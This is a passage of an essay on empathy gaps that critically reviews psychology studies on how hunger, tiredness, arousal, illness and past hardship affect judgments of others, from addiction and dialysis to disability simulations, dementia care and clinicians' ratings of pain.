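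Another doubt, raised by Imhoff and Schmidt (2014) in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, is that some of the aroused men may have clicked almost at random because they had to switch between pictures, a gauge of their arousal and the questions. On the questions where Ariely and Loewenstein expected arousal to raise the answers, the men averaged 36 when calm and 53 when aroused, and random clicking would also bring the average close to 50. But the question about withdrawal counts against this explanation, because the aroused men's average answer to it should have fallen well below 92 if many of them had been clicking at random.

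Imhoff and Schmidt ran two laboratory experiments of their own, in which 84 and 86 men and women listened to either erotic or neutral stories. Arousal made both sexes more willing to do things that people usually avoid for fear of what others would think, but only when those things were sexual. This makes random clicking an unlikely explanation. However, they left out the questions about date rape because they wanted questions that suited both sexes. The experiments therefore support the general effect but didn't retest whether aroused men are more willing to ignore a refusal, which is the most morally important question.

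A New Zealand thesis, *Love on the Brain*, tried to replicate the original study with 91 men and women who watched explicit video clips. Arousal again affected their sexual decisions, but less than it had in 2006. A smaller effect was to be expected, since the first study was small and watching a clip is probably less arousing than masturbating. But the participants' reports of arousal did not match the physiological measurements, so it is hard to say how aroused they were.

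None of these studies asked anyone to judge another person. Ariely and Loewenstein nevertheless suggest that judges and jurors may punish sexual offenders too harshly because they aren't aroused when they decide, and that the law should perhaps treat arousal as a partly mitigating factor, though never as a justification. Their results don't support this, because an aroused man may be more willing to ignore a refusal and still be fully able to stop. A court might also be lenient towards someone in an unusual state that he couldn't have foreseen, but arousal is common and foreseeable.

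### Four cheeseburgers and a tired mother

Nordgren and his colleagues tested judgments of another person by showing 49 students a video of a man eating. The man muttered that he was starving, then finished four cheeseburgers and a large soft drink in three and a half minutes, getting some food on his face. Half the students had not eaten for at least four hours and sat in a room that smelled of popcorn. The others had just eaten a full meal.

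The hungry students rated the man more favourably (3.35 against 2.79 out of 7) and felt less contempt for him (4.23 against 4.96). The researchers also filmed the students' faces, and coders who didn't know who was hungry saw less distaste in the hungry students. The hungry students also rated the man's behaviour, the measure closest to blame, slightly more favourably, but that difference was not statistically reliable.

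Hungry people find cheeseburgers more appealing, so they may have found the video less disgusting without understanding the man's hunger any better. That can't explain the results of an experiment on tiredness, in which 102 students read about a mother who had been up most of the night with a teething baby. In a shop the next morning, she is five cents short of the price of baby formula, and when the cashier refuses to sell it to her, she shouts racial insults at him. Students who had done 20 minutes of tiring memory exercises rated her behaviour at 2.73 out of 7, while those who had done a much easier version rated it at 2.02. Asking rested students to judge as if they were tired made almost no difference (2.11).

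In another experiment, 149 students, some hungry, some tired and some neither, each judged the mother or the man with the cheeseburgers. The table gives their average compassion for each person on a scale from 1 to 7.

| State of the judge | Compassion for the tired mother | Compassion for the hungry man |
|---|---|---|
| Tired | 5.13 | 2.87 |
| Hungry | 4.51 | 3.56 |
| Neither | 4.34 | 2.78 |

Tired students were kinder to the mother and hungry students were kinder to the man, but neither group was much kinder to the other person. So discomfort in general doesn't seem to make people lenient. If this holds for addiction, being hungry won't help a judge understand a heroin user.

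These experiments are the most relevant to judging people who give in to an impulse, and they show that a judge's own state affects her verdict. They don't show that the comfortable students were too harsh, because nobody measured how hungry the man in the video was, and the mother was fictional. A tired reader may also have been too lenient toward the mother and thought too little about the cashier.

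### From "I could resist" to "they are to blame"

Nordgren and his colleagues think comfortable people are harsh because they overestimate self-control, beginning with their own. *The Restraint Bias* (Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt, 2009) gave its name to people's tendency to overestimate how well they can control their impulses.

In one experiment in his thesis, Nordgren stopped people on their way into or out of a cafeteria and let them choose one of seven snacks. Anyone who brought the snack back uneaten a week later would receive €4 and could keep it. All 79 people in the analysis said they intended to bring it back. Those who had just eaten were more confident of controlling their hunger (4.91 against 4.32 out of 7) and tended to choose snacks they liked better. Of this group, 39% brought the snack back, compared with 60% of those who had been hungry, though the difference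 narrowly missed statistical significance.

Altogether, 40 of the 79 didn't do what they had said they would. That looks like overconfidence even among the hungry, though some of the 40 may have forgotten or decided that €4 wasn't worth the trip.

Overconfidence may also affect real attempts to quit smoking. The Psychologist describes a study of 55 people who had not smoked for at least three weeks. Those who believed they had more control over their impulses made less effort to avoid temptations such as being around smokers. Four months later, people with an inflated sense of control were more likely to have started smoking again. The researchers did not manipulate anyone's confidence, so other differences between participants could have caused the relapses.

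Suppose a mother has promised a family court that she will stop drinking, and starts again within a month. The judge, who has never had trouble with alcohol, thinks she would stop for her own children. She concludes that the mother could have stopped too, and must care more about drink than about her children. But the judge may overrate her own self-control, and even if she is right about herself, she has never had to resist a craving like the mother's. The relapse is also weak evidence of what the mother cares about, because people who want to quit can still relapse, as Coleridge did with opium despite hiring porters to stop him.

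Van Boven and colleagues similarly worry that policy makers who don't appreciate the force of craving may exaggerate how much addicts can control their habit.

The evidence for this reasoning is limited. Nordgren and his colleagues tested it in only one experiment, in which 78 men recalled a sexual act they regretted, then watched either an erotic film or a fashion show. The aroused men judged their past behaviour less harshly (3.87 against 3.06 out of 7) and thought they had less control over their sexual urges (4.01 against 4.70). Beliefs about control statistically accounted for part of the difference in self-judgment, but this result was only borderline significant (p = .05).

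These men were judging their own acts. According to a later chapter of the thesis, beliefs about control also explained why the full students judged the man with the cheeseburgers more harshly, but the measures listed for that experiment include no question about control. It is plausible that people blame others because they overrate self-control, but these experiments don't establish it.

According to the Kellogg School of Management, Nordgren concluded that observers should think twice before judging people who give in to temptation, because most of us overestimate our own control. This is sensible advice, but if the judge discovers that she too would have gone back to drinking, she learns that she is no better than the mother, not that either of them was unable to stop.

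### How much control craving leaves

A calm judge who is wrong about how craving feels could still be right about how much control it leaves. The psychologist Gene Heyman and the philosopher Hanna Pickard argue that people with addictions keep a good deal of control over their drug use. Heyman points to surveys in which most people who have ever been addicted to a drug have since stopped, many without treatment and often because of work, money or family. Pickard points to treatment programmes that offer modest rewards, such as shopping vouchers, for clean drug tests. These programmes help many people to abstain, which would be hard to explain if craving left them no choice.

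Both sides can cite the opioid research. Patients in the study by Giordano and colleagues had to keep passing urine tests to stay in it, and 13 did so for eight weeks. But they were taking medication that reduces craving, and another 13 dropped out or failed the tests.

Loewenstein doesn't deny that addicts make decisions. His 1996 paper opens with the addiction researcher Avrum Goldstein's account, in which relapse is "always preceded by a decision to use" but is provoked by craving. So the disagreement is mostly about how free such a decision is.

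*Picoeconomics of Addiction* (2018) accepts that arousal makes rewards more attractive, but argues that many short-term preferences can't be due to arousal. The formula for delayed rewards shows how such preferences could arise without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drink tonight is worth 50 to someone, that the benefits of staying sober are worth 100 but come two days later, and that k is 1 per day. Tonight the drink is worth 50 and sobriety is worth 100/3, or about 33, so he drinks. A week earlier, the drink was worth 50/8 (about 6) and sobriety 100/10 (10), so he sincerely planned not to drink. His preference reversed without any change in his bodily state. If many relapses are like this, a judge who imagined craving perfectly would still not fully understand them.

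Loewenstein's side can reply to Heyman and Pickard that control comes in degrees. How much we blame someone usually depends on how hard it would have been to act differently, and a person free of craving is likely to underestimate that difficulty. The surveys show that most people stop eventually, but refusing may still have been hard on the evening they relapsed. Someone with a 98% chance of refusing a drink on any given day has only about a 13% chance of getting through 100 days without one, if each day is independent of the others. The judge may therefore be wrong to think that staying sober all summer would have been easy, even if the mother could have refused each drink she took.

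This reply also makes blame a matter of degree, and it doesn't excuse everyone who gives in to a craving. Nordgren writes that acting on impulse does not remove responsibility. Pickard separates responsibility from blame, and thinks clinicians can hold patients responsible for using drugs without condemning them.

A court could also blame the mother for something she did while calm, such as keeping wine in the house. The restraint bias is a partial excuse, because she may have believed that she could leave it alone, just as a smoker who isn't craving may accept an invitation to a party full of smokers. The excuse is weaker after her third relapse than after her first, because by the third she has good reason to distrust her confidence, even if she can't remember how the craving felt.

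## Whether the person in the hot state judges any better

Even if comfortable people misjudge pain and craving, a judge who is in pain or craving isn't automatically right when the two disagree. Strong feelings can mislead people about what they will want tomorrow and about what others feel. People also often overestimate how miserable others are, while the official is likely to make the opposite mistake about sleeplessness.

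### Changing one's mind in labour

A woman's wishes about pain relief in childbirth can change within hours. Van Boven and colleagues describe a 1984 study in which Christensen-Szalanski asked women about anaesthesia a month before labour and again during it. The women preferred to avoid anaesthesia beforehand and in early labour, but shifted strongly towards wanting it as their discomfort grew.

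These women may have underestimated the pain, which would make their later preference the better informed one. But a woman may also have good reasons to avoid anaesthesia, such as wanting to be alert when the baby arrives, and those reasons remain good even if pain makes her forget them. Loewenstein thinks that a strong visceral state narrows attention to whatever would relieve it. His theory therefore fits the change of mind equally well whether the later preference was a correction or a mistake.

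People in a hot state can also misjudge others in the same state. In the dancing experiment, students with a real offer wanted about $34 more to perform than they thought another student would want. Among students who only imagined the offer, the difference was about $8. Van Boven and colleagues conclude that being embarrassed strengthens people's belief that they are more easily embarrassed than others. White and Van Boven found a similar pattern after the September 11 attacks, Hurricane Katrina and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. People thought their own reactions were more intense than other people's, and the difference faded as their feelings subsided. So someone in great distress may think others in the same position feel it less, which would make her a poor judge between herself and them.

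### The will to live

For dying patients, the choice between a hot and a cold judgment can matter a great deal. In *Will to live in the terminally ill* (1999), Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to rate their will to live twice a day on a 100-millimetre line. The ratings were usually stable, with median changes of less than 10 mm. But each patient's largest change averaged 33.1 mm within 12 hours and 68.0 mm within 30 days, so some patients may have wanted to die in the evening but not the next morning.

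Depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and a general sense of well-being best predicted patients' ratings of their will to live. Van Boven and colleagues describe the will to live as strongly correlated with passing pain, depression and anxiety, but the researchers also measured pain and it was not among the four main predictors. According to *Clinical briefs*, depression and anxiety mattered most at first, and breathlessness did as death approached. Chochinov and colleagues concluded that requests to die are often transient, and that only a sustained wish should count in decisions about hastening death. However, PsychiatryOnline describes an analysis in which 58% of patients kept a high will to live throughout, 18% lost theirs and 10% gained one.

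These swings look like a hot-to-cold gap, in which an anxious patient judges all later hours by one bad one. But nobody asked the patients to predict how they would feel the next day, so the study shows that their wishes changed, not that they were mistaken. Van Boven and colleagues doubt that short-lived feelings should influence a wish with long-term consequences. Yet if a man has two weeks to live, his breathlessness may last, and a bad evening may be a fair sample of the time he has left. Requiring a sustained wish is still sensible because it protects people from a decision made on one bad night.

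In a study by Bryce and others, people under 40 would give up a median of 21.6 months of life for a better death, for example one with less pain and more family support, while the median for people over 40 was zero. Van Boven and colleagues think people value life more as they come closer to losing it. They may be right, but most 45-year-olds aren't close to death. The younger group may also have been right about what a good death is worth. Van Boven and colleagues concede in a footnote to these studies that empathy gaps "do not imply which preference is correct".

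### A week on dialysis

Healthy people rate life on kidney dialysis lower than patients do. This looks like the impact bias, but the difference alone doesn't show that healthy people are wrong. Patients may hide how bad they feel from their families and doctors, or remember their good days better than their bad ones.

To get around this problem, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, measured the moods of 49 patients with kidney failure during their daily lives. The patients had dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, for about three hours three times a week. The researchers matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times through the day, and they rated the mood they had just been in from −2 (very unpleasant)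 to 2 (very pleasant). Afterwards, the healthy people estimated what their mood would be if they were on dialysis, and the patients estimated what theirs would be if they had never been ill.

| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Own estimate for a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Estimate for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
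| Estimate for life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The measured moods of the dialysis patients and the healthy people differed by only 0.13, which could be due to chance. The healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by about 1.05 compared with a typical week. They thought they would be in a bad mood on average, but the patients were in a fairly good one.

The patients also didn't realize how little their illness had changed their mood. They thought they would average 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above the 0.83 that healthy people reported. Like the healthy people, they were roughly right about their own condition but misjudged the other group's, even though they had been on dialysis for 3.3 years on average and described life with it accurately.

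Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, so the study might have missed the unhappiest ones. To check, the researchers gave a short questionnaire to many of those who had declined. Their average mood was 0.74, about the same as the participants'.

### Adaptation or a different scale

Riis and colleagues think the patients had adapted to the illness, so their mood had largely returned to normal. The patients may instead have started to use the scale differently. After three years of kidney failure, a person might call an afternoon "very pleasant" when a healthy person would call it only "slightly pleasant", so the two groups could give equal ratings even if the patients' mood was worse.

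The researchers couldn't rule this out but thought it unlikely. In their earlier work, patients and healthy people disagreed more when the points on the scale were clearly defined. If they had disagreed because they used words differently, clear definitions should have reduced the disagreement. The dialysis patients also rated their own health much worse than the healthy people rated theirs (3.8 against 2.2, where 5 is poor), so they hadn't redefined every scale to suit their condition.

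One result does look a little like the effect of a changed scale. Patients rated their tiredness at 2.1 out of 6, the same as healthy people, although many patients who declined to take part said the treatment had left them too tired to fill in the short questionnaire. Perhaps the tiredness lasted only a few hours, or perhaps a 2 meant something different to the patients. But for the healthy people's prediction to be correct, a changed scale would have to hide a difference of more than a full point on a scale four points long. Adaptation is a more plausible explanation for most of that difference.

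Kidney failure can still do serious harm to patients who are cheerful. Riis and colleagues point out that people care about meaning and achievement as well as mood, and a cheerful patient may regret having had to give up her career. But ministers who imagine dialysis as constant misery could spend too little on conditions such as depression, which directly affects mood.

### Half an hour in a blindfold

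Teachers and charities sometimes try to correct such mistakes by letting people experience a disability. Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015), in *Stumbling in Their Shoes*, tested this with blindness in two experiments. Randomly chosen students wore blindfolds for about 30 minutes while they poured water, sorted coins and found their way around a building. The comparison groups included students who did the same tasks with normal sight and students who watched someone else do them. Everyone then rated how well blind people could do various jobs and live independently.

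Silverman reports in *The Perils of Playing Blind* that across the two experiments, 52% of the blindfolded students thought the average blind person was less able to live independently than the average sighted person, compared with 32% of the other students. The blindfolded students also thought blind people felt more fear, confusion and distress from day to day, feelings they had just had themselves. A few said "thank God I'm not blind" as they took the blindfold off.

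The students had experienced something like becoming blind, but they used that experience to judge what being blind is like. Most blind people have had years to learn how to pour water without spilling it. In a talk, *The Impact of Disability Simulations*, Silverman (2017) described how students graphed how limiting they thought blindness would be for them over three years. Nearly everyone, blindfolded or not, rated the first days 9 or 10 out of 10. Both groups expected life to get easier after that, but the blindfold made students expect slower improvement.

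These experiments also show only a difference between groups, because nobody compared the ratings with how well blind people cook or teach. But half an hour of fumbling without training is poor evidence of how well they do either. The students' pessimism also fits badly with a survey of 500 blind adults, whose average life satisfaction was well above the middle of the scale.

Simulating a disability does seem to make people more sympathetic. In 1972, Clore and Jeffery had students travel around a campus in a wheelchair for 25 minutes. Four months later, these students were more likely than others to volunteer to help a disabled person. Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb (2017), in *Crip for a Day*, found that people felt warmer towards disabled people after simulating several impairments, but were no more positive about interacting with them. In one of the two experiments, they also felt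 more pity.

So empathic concern can rise while people's judgments get worse. A preschool aide who tried a wheelchair to understand a boy with cerebral palsy began pushing his wheelchair for him, although he could already wheel himself. A family judge who had spent half an hour in a blindfold might feel great sympathy for a blind father and wrongly doubt that he could look after a toddler.

If the problem with simulations is that they show only the beginning, an exercise that teaches people to cope should have the opposite effect. *Disability Simulations* (Silverman, 2017) describes one in which therapy students learned to move from a chair into a wheelchair and to make a sandwich with their weaker hand. Afterwards, they thought people with such disabilities were happier and healthier than they had previously believed. But the students could probably tell what the exercise was meant to teach,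 and some may have answered accordingly.

### Deciding for someone with dementia

A relative often has to choose treatment for someone with advanced dementia who can no longer choose it herself. The relative needs to know how good the patient finds her own life, but relatives and carers tend to guess too low. In *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer’s Disease (QoL-AD)*, 1,330 people with dementia rated their own quality of life at 33.2 points on average, while relatives or professional carers rated it at 29.8. In *Generic quality of life assessment in dementia patients*, relatives and carers gave lower ratings when the dementia was more severe, but the patients' own ratings showed no reliable decline.

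The patients could be the mistaken ones, since dementia may keep them from noticing what they have lost. Older people often underestimate their own mental decline, and some lose money because of it. But *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* cites evidence that people with mild to moderate dementia can rate their quality of life reliably. And if a woman isn't distressed by her failing memory, a daughter who rates her mother's life as miserable may be reporting her own grief. Adam Smith noticed the same thing in people who pity a madman who is laughing and singing.

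Nurses may be less prone to this. Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues (2020) found in *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia* that home-care nurses' ratings followed patients' own reports more closely than relatives' ratings did. But in care homes, Robertson, Cooper and colleagues (2017) found in *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia* no overall difference between the ratings of relatives and staff. These findings are compatible, because two groups can give the same average rating while one is better at telling which patients are doing well.

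In *The economics of decision-making in dementia care and related life-limiting illness*, a review of 62 studies, Maksimovic, Grassi and colleagues (2026) report that relatives tend to overestimate how much patients want treatment that prolongs life. Relatives who underestimate a patient's quality of life might be expected to want less treatment for her, but the review suggests that they are afraid of doing too little. Guilt may also play a part. In one study, nursing-home staff said that relatives who felt guilty chose more aggressive care, though the relatives themselves talked about obligation and commitment. A relative's decision therefore depends on more than her estimate of the patient's suffering, and correcting that estimate might not change the decision.

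Maksimovic and colleagues classed only two of the 62 studies as evidence about the empathy gap, and neither tests it well. For one of them, *Advance Care Planning in Dementia* (2016), Harrison Dening, King and colleagues interviewed 60 people with early dementia and their family carers. Each pair considered treatment in the patient's present state, after a severe stroke with coma, and with terminal cancer. They agreed fairly well about the present but less about the imagined illnesses, for which the carers wanted more treatment. But the patients were imagining the coma too, so both people were in a cold state with respect to it, and a hot-cold gap between them can't explain why they disagreed.

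In the other study, a survey experiment by Nicholas and colleagues, people were less willing to choose life-sustaining treatment for a patient who had dementia, and tended to disregard the patient's wish for it. When they didn't know what the patient wanted, they were more likely to follow their own preferences, as the dual judgment model would predict. The danger in this study was too little treatment, while in the study of carers it was too much. This may be because surveys like this often question members of the public, who don't have to live with the decision.

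Van Boven and colleagues note that doctors can relieve the suffering that unwanted treatment causes, but nobody can reverse a death that follows from withholding treatment the patient wanted. This is a reason to treat when in doubt, though a weaker one for dementia than for many other illnesses, because a patient who can no longer speak may be unable to ask anyone to stop, and nobody can undo past suffering.

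### Why people err in both directions

Van Boven and colleagues think both biases arise when people fail to foresee how they will deal with their own emotions, so which bias researchers find may depend on what they measure. Someone who has to dance in front of a class can tell himself that it is only a silly experiment, and then feel better than he expected. If he refuses instead, embarrassment has affected his behaviour more than he expected. So studies of reported feelings should tend to find overestimates, and studies of behaviour underestimates. Van Boven and colleagues also link the empathy gap to drives such as craving, which suggests that the bias may also depend on how long the state lasts, with people underestimating passing states and overestimating lasting conditions.

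The table compares both ideas with six findings. The gambling finding, from Andrade and Van Boven, is that people who turn down a bet underestimate how bad they will feel if they learn they would have won.

| What people predicted | Their error | What researchers measured | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment they would want for delaying a cigarette | Underestimated | Behaviour | Minutes |
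| How much exclusion from a ball game hurt a player on another team | Underestimated | Feelings | Minutes |
| Their displeasure at having refused a winning bet | Underestimated | Feelings | Probably brief |
| Their mood on Valentine's Day after a break-up | Underestimated | Feelings | Weeks or months |
| How irritating continual noise would become | Underestimated | Feelings | Months or years |
| Their mood on dialysis | Overestimated | Feelings | Years |

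The distinction between feelings and behaviour fits the cases poorly, because people underestimated feelings in four of the six, as they also did in the last of the torture studies. The length of the experience fits better, except for noise and Valentine's Day. The table is a harsh test, because several of its findings are known for being exceptions to the impact bias. A random selection of studies would probably contain more overestimates of feelings.

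Van Boven and colleagues' idea that the error depends on distraction may explain the exceptions, but it is easy to apply after the fact. To test it properly, researchers would have to measure how often a situation reminds people of their feelings before finding out which way those people's predictions were wrong.

A simpler possibility is that people mostly imagine the beginning of an experience. They may picture it too faintly, and also forget that they will get used to it. They would then underestimate experiences that last only minutes or hours, which leave no time to adapt, and overestimate those that last for years if they do adapt. People don't seem to adapt to noise, which would explain why they underestimate it even though it lasts.

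If this is right, healthy people should be less pessimistic about the first week of dialysis than about the third year, and might even underestimate how bad that week is. Riis and colleagues couldn't check this, because all their patients had been on dialysis for at least three months. Someone could test it by measuring patients' moods from their first treatment on.

### Vivid imagination and a calm judge

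Roderick Firth's ideal observer wouldn't make the blindfolded students' mistake, because it would imagine an ordinary day in a woman's third year of blindness as vividly as her frightening first morning. People can't imagine a whole life at once, and they are likely to picture its most dramatic moments. Telling a judge to imagine suffering more vividly may therefore make her less accurate about a lasting condition, even if it makes her more accurate about a short one.

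Firth also wanted his observer to be dispassionate, and the dying patients make that harder to reconcile with a perfect imagination. Suppose that at ten in the evening a man is anxious, short of breath and wants to die, but at breakfast he is glad to be alive. If Adam Smith was right that vivid imagination brings feeling with it, an observer who imagined the man's evening perfectly would share some of his panic. Its attention might then narrow as his does, and it might forget how he feels at breakfast.

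An observer that felt nothing would avoid this, but it might not be neutral between the man's two wishes. Its calm is much more like his state in the morning, so if it formed preferences as calm people do, it would tend to favor his morning wish whether or not that wish was right. Firth could reply that a mind without emotions wouldn't form preferences that way, and would simply respond to the facts. But it would already know every fact about both wishes, including how long each lasted and what caused it. Firth's conditions include no rule for how much weight it should give each wish.

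## Whether experience, practice or asking narrows the gap

A ministry that distrusts both comfortable and suffering judges might appoint people who have suffered in the past and are calm now. The evidence for this approach is discouraging, though most people expect it to work. Past hardship makes people care more about some sufferers and less about others, and it doesn't seem to make them better at telling what anyone feels. Asking the sufferer works better, though some sufferers can't answer and others aren't believed.

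### Having been through it

Hodges and colleagues showed videos of new mothers to 60 women: 20 who had just had their first child, 20 who were pregnant with their first and 20 who had never been mothers. The viewers who were new mothers were no better than the others at working out what the women in the videos were thinking, and they projected their own experiences onto them. The women in the videos later saw the viewers' responses and perceived more empathy from those whose experience was closer to their own. Feeling understood may be valuable in a friendship, but it is weak evidence that a judge has understood.

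With only 20 women in each group, the study could have missed a modest improvement. *Different faces of empathy* (Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer, 2020) reports four larger studies with 803 people in all. Participants watched young women describe real events in their lives, such as a fight with a parent or signs that a partner was cheating. They then rated how strongly each woman felt ten emotions, and the researchers compared these ratings with the woman's own. Participants who had been through something similar were less accurate than those who had not, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

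In the first two studies, people with more similar experience were less accurate only if the researchers had told them to concentrate on how the woman felt. In that group, accuracy was nearly half a standard deviation lower for each additional standard deviation of similar experience. Among people told to imagine themselves in her place, past experience made almost no difference. This contrast is evidence against the explanation that some people tend to choose high numbers on rating scales, and so both report more similar experience and exaggerate the emotions. That tendency should have produced the link in both groups.

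Israelashvili and colleagues think people's own memories made their judgements less accurate. In the second study, participants were slightly less accurate if they first said how they would have felt themselves. In the fourth, people with similar experience found the videos more distressing, which partly explained their errors. The women in the first study rated their emotions about a year after filming and may have misremembered them, but the result was the same in the third study, where the women rated their emotions straight away. The evidence is still only correlational, because researchers can't randomly assign people to experiences such as being cheated on.

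General knowledge may help more than personal experience. In Lewis, Hodges and colleagues' *Reading Between the Minds*, 161 people tried to infer the thoughts of new mothers, and guesses that fitted common stereotypes of new mothers were more accurate. Someone can learn what new mothers typically worry about without having a baby. Similarly, an official might learn more from reading about what happens to people who are kept awake than from remembering her own worst week of sleep.

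### Harsher on people who give up

Having been through a hardship can make people more compassionate towards others facing it. Ruttan and two colleagues cite a study by Batson and others in which people who had had acne when they were younger felt more compassion for a teenager with acne. *Do Histories of Painful Life Experiences Affect the Expression of Empathy* describes another in which people with experience of abuse felt more empathy for a rape victim. But the people in these studies were judging someone who was still going through an ordeal, while courts and employers more often judge someone who has failed to cope with one.

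In *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015) tested how people judge such failures. In one study, 54 people at a charity-style plunge into icy water near Chicago read about Pat, who wanted to take part but couldn't stand the cold and went home. Some read about him while waiting for their turn, and others within a week after their plunge. In another study, 135 students judged an employee who was too tired to finish a 20-minute memory test. Some had just taken the test themselves, some had taken it a week earlier and others had only seen a description of it. The other studies compared people who had been unemployed or bullied with people who had not.

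| Person judged | Judge endured it before | Judge never endured it | Judge enduring it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pat, who backs out of the plunge (compassion, 1–7) | 3.54 | 4.60 | not tested |
| Employee who can't finish the test (competence, 0–100) | 41.9 | 47.4 | 54.3 |
| Unemployed man who starts selling drugs (compassion, 1–7) | 4.36 | 4.78 | 5.15 |
| Bullied student who attacks the bullies and others nearby (compassion, 1–7) | 4.89 | 5.43 | not tested |
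| Bullied student who goes on enduring it (compassion, 1–7) | 5.98 | 5.68 | not tested |

People who had come through a hardship were the harshest on those who failed to cope with it. They were, if anything, slightly kinder to the student who coped with being bullied. When the student attacked people out of grief for a dead sibling, a history of being bullied made no difference to how people judged the student, so having endured bullying hadn't made them less tolerant of violence in general.

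Ruttan and colleagues explain the harshness by combining the empathy gap with pride. People can't recall how bad the experience felt, but they know they got through it, so they wonder why someone else can't. Consistent with this, people who had once been unemployed rated unemployment as less difficult to overcome (4.60 out of 7) than people who had never been unemployed (5.01) or were looking for work at the time (5.48).

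The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. In the two studies with three groups, the researchers compared people who had endured the hardship with the other two groups combined. If the groups were about equal in size, neither study shows a statistically reliable difference between people who had endured the hardship and people who never had. The evidence is clearer that people in the middle of a hardship were kinder than people who had got over it. In the plunge study, the people who had "never endured" the water were about to jump into it, and some may have felt for Pat because they were dreading it too. People who have found work again may rate unemployment as easier to overcome because it was easier for them.

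A harsh judgment can still be correct. A man who was unemployed for a year may know better than most that few unemployed people turn to selling drugs. The studies measured compassion and approval, but not whether the harsher judges had underestimated how bad the hardship felt.

Still, most people don't expect this. When the researchers asked 112 people which of two teachers would punish the violent student more leniently, 99 chose the one who had overcome bullying as a teenager. A mother who has started drinking again might likewise hope for a judge who once gave up alcohol, but that could be a mistake if the pattern extends to addiction, which the studies didn't cover. The sleepless detainee might also do badly with an official who once got through three nights of military training and is proud of it.

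### Getting used to it

Someone who has experienced something many times may be a worse guide to how it feels the first time. Van Boven and colleagues describe experiments by the psychologist Troy Campbell and others, in which people copied out a mildly funny joke either once or five times. Those who copied it five times found it less funny, and expected other people to find it less funny on first hearing it. They didn't allow enough for how far their own reactions had faded. The researchers found the same with shocking pictures of the singer Lady Gaga, film of motorcycle stunts and the noise of vacuum cleaners.

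This is a cold-to-hot gap that comes from too much experience. A night-shift worker who is used to missing sleep might therefore judge the detainee's second night less accurately than someone who rarely misses any. But hearing a stale joke is very different from being exhausted, and people may not get used to every kind of suffering.

*Hot Pain, Cold Empathy*, a sociological study from August 2026, suggests that people also play down serious suffering that is familiar to them. In interviews, 44 people talked about their own painful experiences and ranked several painful situations by severity. They consistently ranked the familiar pain as less severe. The study concludes that experience makes people more confident that they understand others' pain but reduces their empathy for it.

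It's also possible that these people were right. Dialysis patients think life on dialysis is better than healthy people imagine, and they seem to be correct. People who have been through a bereavement or a long illness may know that it is more bearable than it looks. To tell whether they know this or have forgotten how bad it was, researchers would need to ask people how bad the pain is while they are in it, and compare their answers with what other people say.

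People who have felt a pain can also feel it again too easily when they see someone else in pain. Derbyshire, Osborn and Brown (2013), in *Feeling the pain of others is associated with self-other confusion*, showed people photographs of someone eating an ice lolly. When the person in the photograph looked pained, viewers with very sensitive teeth reported feeling pain themselves 40% of the time. Those with moderately sensitive teeth did so 23% of the time, and the rest never did.

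This is good evidence that people can share a pain they know well. It also counts against Loewenstein's view that people rarely feel a past pain again, although viewers with sensitive teeth may have felt the pain recently. But the most sensitive viewers also felt pain 19% of the time when the person ate the ice lolly with no sign of discomfort. Their pain came from their own experience of toothache, since the person apparently felt none. Edward Gibson's audience similarly imagined pain that he didn't feel.

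### A mug of one's own

Giving judges a small sample of the experience when they have to decide has worked better than relying on their past experience. Buyer's agents had been offering too little for other people's mugs, so Van Boven and colleagues gave some agents a mug to keep. Those agents thought they would want $5.91 to sell it, while agents without a mug imagined wanting $5.06. The agents with mugs also offered owners more ($6.24 against $5.36) and made higher profits.

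In the earlier experiment, the most profitable offer was $8. If that was still true, owning a mug moved agents' offers about a third of the way there. The result also gives the dual judgment model some of the causal evidence it had lacked, because when the researchers changed what agents predicted for themselves, the agents' offers to others changed too. But owning a mug may simply have made agents think that mugs were worth more. And because agents had been bidding too low, anything that raised their bids would have raised their profits, even if they understood the owners no better.

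A sample of an experience may also need to be fresh. In the ice-water study of memory scores, people who had been comfortable for only ten minutes already blamed the cold less for poor scores. So an official might have to be short of sleep while she writes her ruling, which would also make other mistakes more likely. The study of blindfolded students shows that a sample can also mislead people if it resembles only the first half-hour of a lasting condition.

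Practice with feedback helped the agents too, but what they learned didn't carry over to a different object. In another experiment, agents made offers to four owners in turn and found out each time how they had done. Their offers rose, while owners' prices stayed the same. The researchers then replaced the object with a different one that cost about the same in the shops, and the agents' first offers were again far too low. They had apparently learned what people wanted for a mug without learning that people get attached to their things. A longer experiment with many different objects might have taught them that.

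People get even less useful feedback in ordinary life. Most adults have often asked for help and been asked for it, yet they underestimate how willing others are to help when asked directly, by as much as 50% in some studies. People in more collectivist cultures don't seem to make this mistake, according to Van Boven and colleagues. They may have had more practice at considering how others feel, or the people around them may refuse less often, which would make their answers easier to predict.

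### Doctors and nurses

Doctors and nurses have more practice at judging pain than almost anyone, and they can also ask their patients about it. Yet when Prkachin, Solomon and Ross reviewed 40 years of research in *Underestimation of Pain by Health-Care Providers*, they concluded that health professionals tend to rate pain lower than patients do.

The error is sometimes modest. In *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians* (2022), emergency doctors rated the pain of 77 patients at 6.3 out of 10 on average, while the patients rated it at 7.0. The doctors' rating was lower than the patient's in 70% of cases and higher in 17%. The averages differed by only 0.7, so most of the underestimates must have been small, or some of the overestimates must have been large.

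The gap looks worse for severe pain. 48% of the patients rated their pain at 8 or more, but the doctors rated only 26% of them that high. This fits the projection formula, but any careful guesser would produce some of the same pattern. A doctor who isn't sure how much someone hurts will tend to avoid the ends of the scale, so she will rate the worst pain too low and the mildest too high. The difference between the averages is therefore a better measure of bias.

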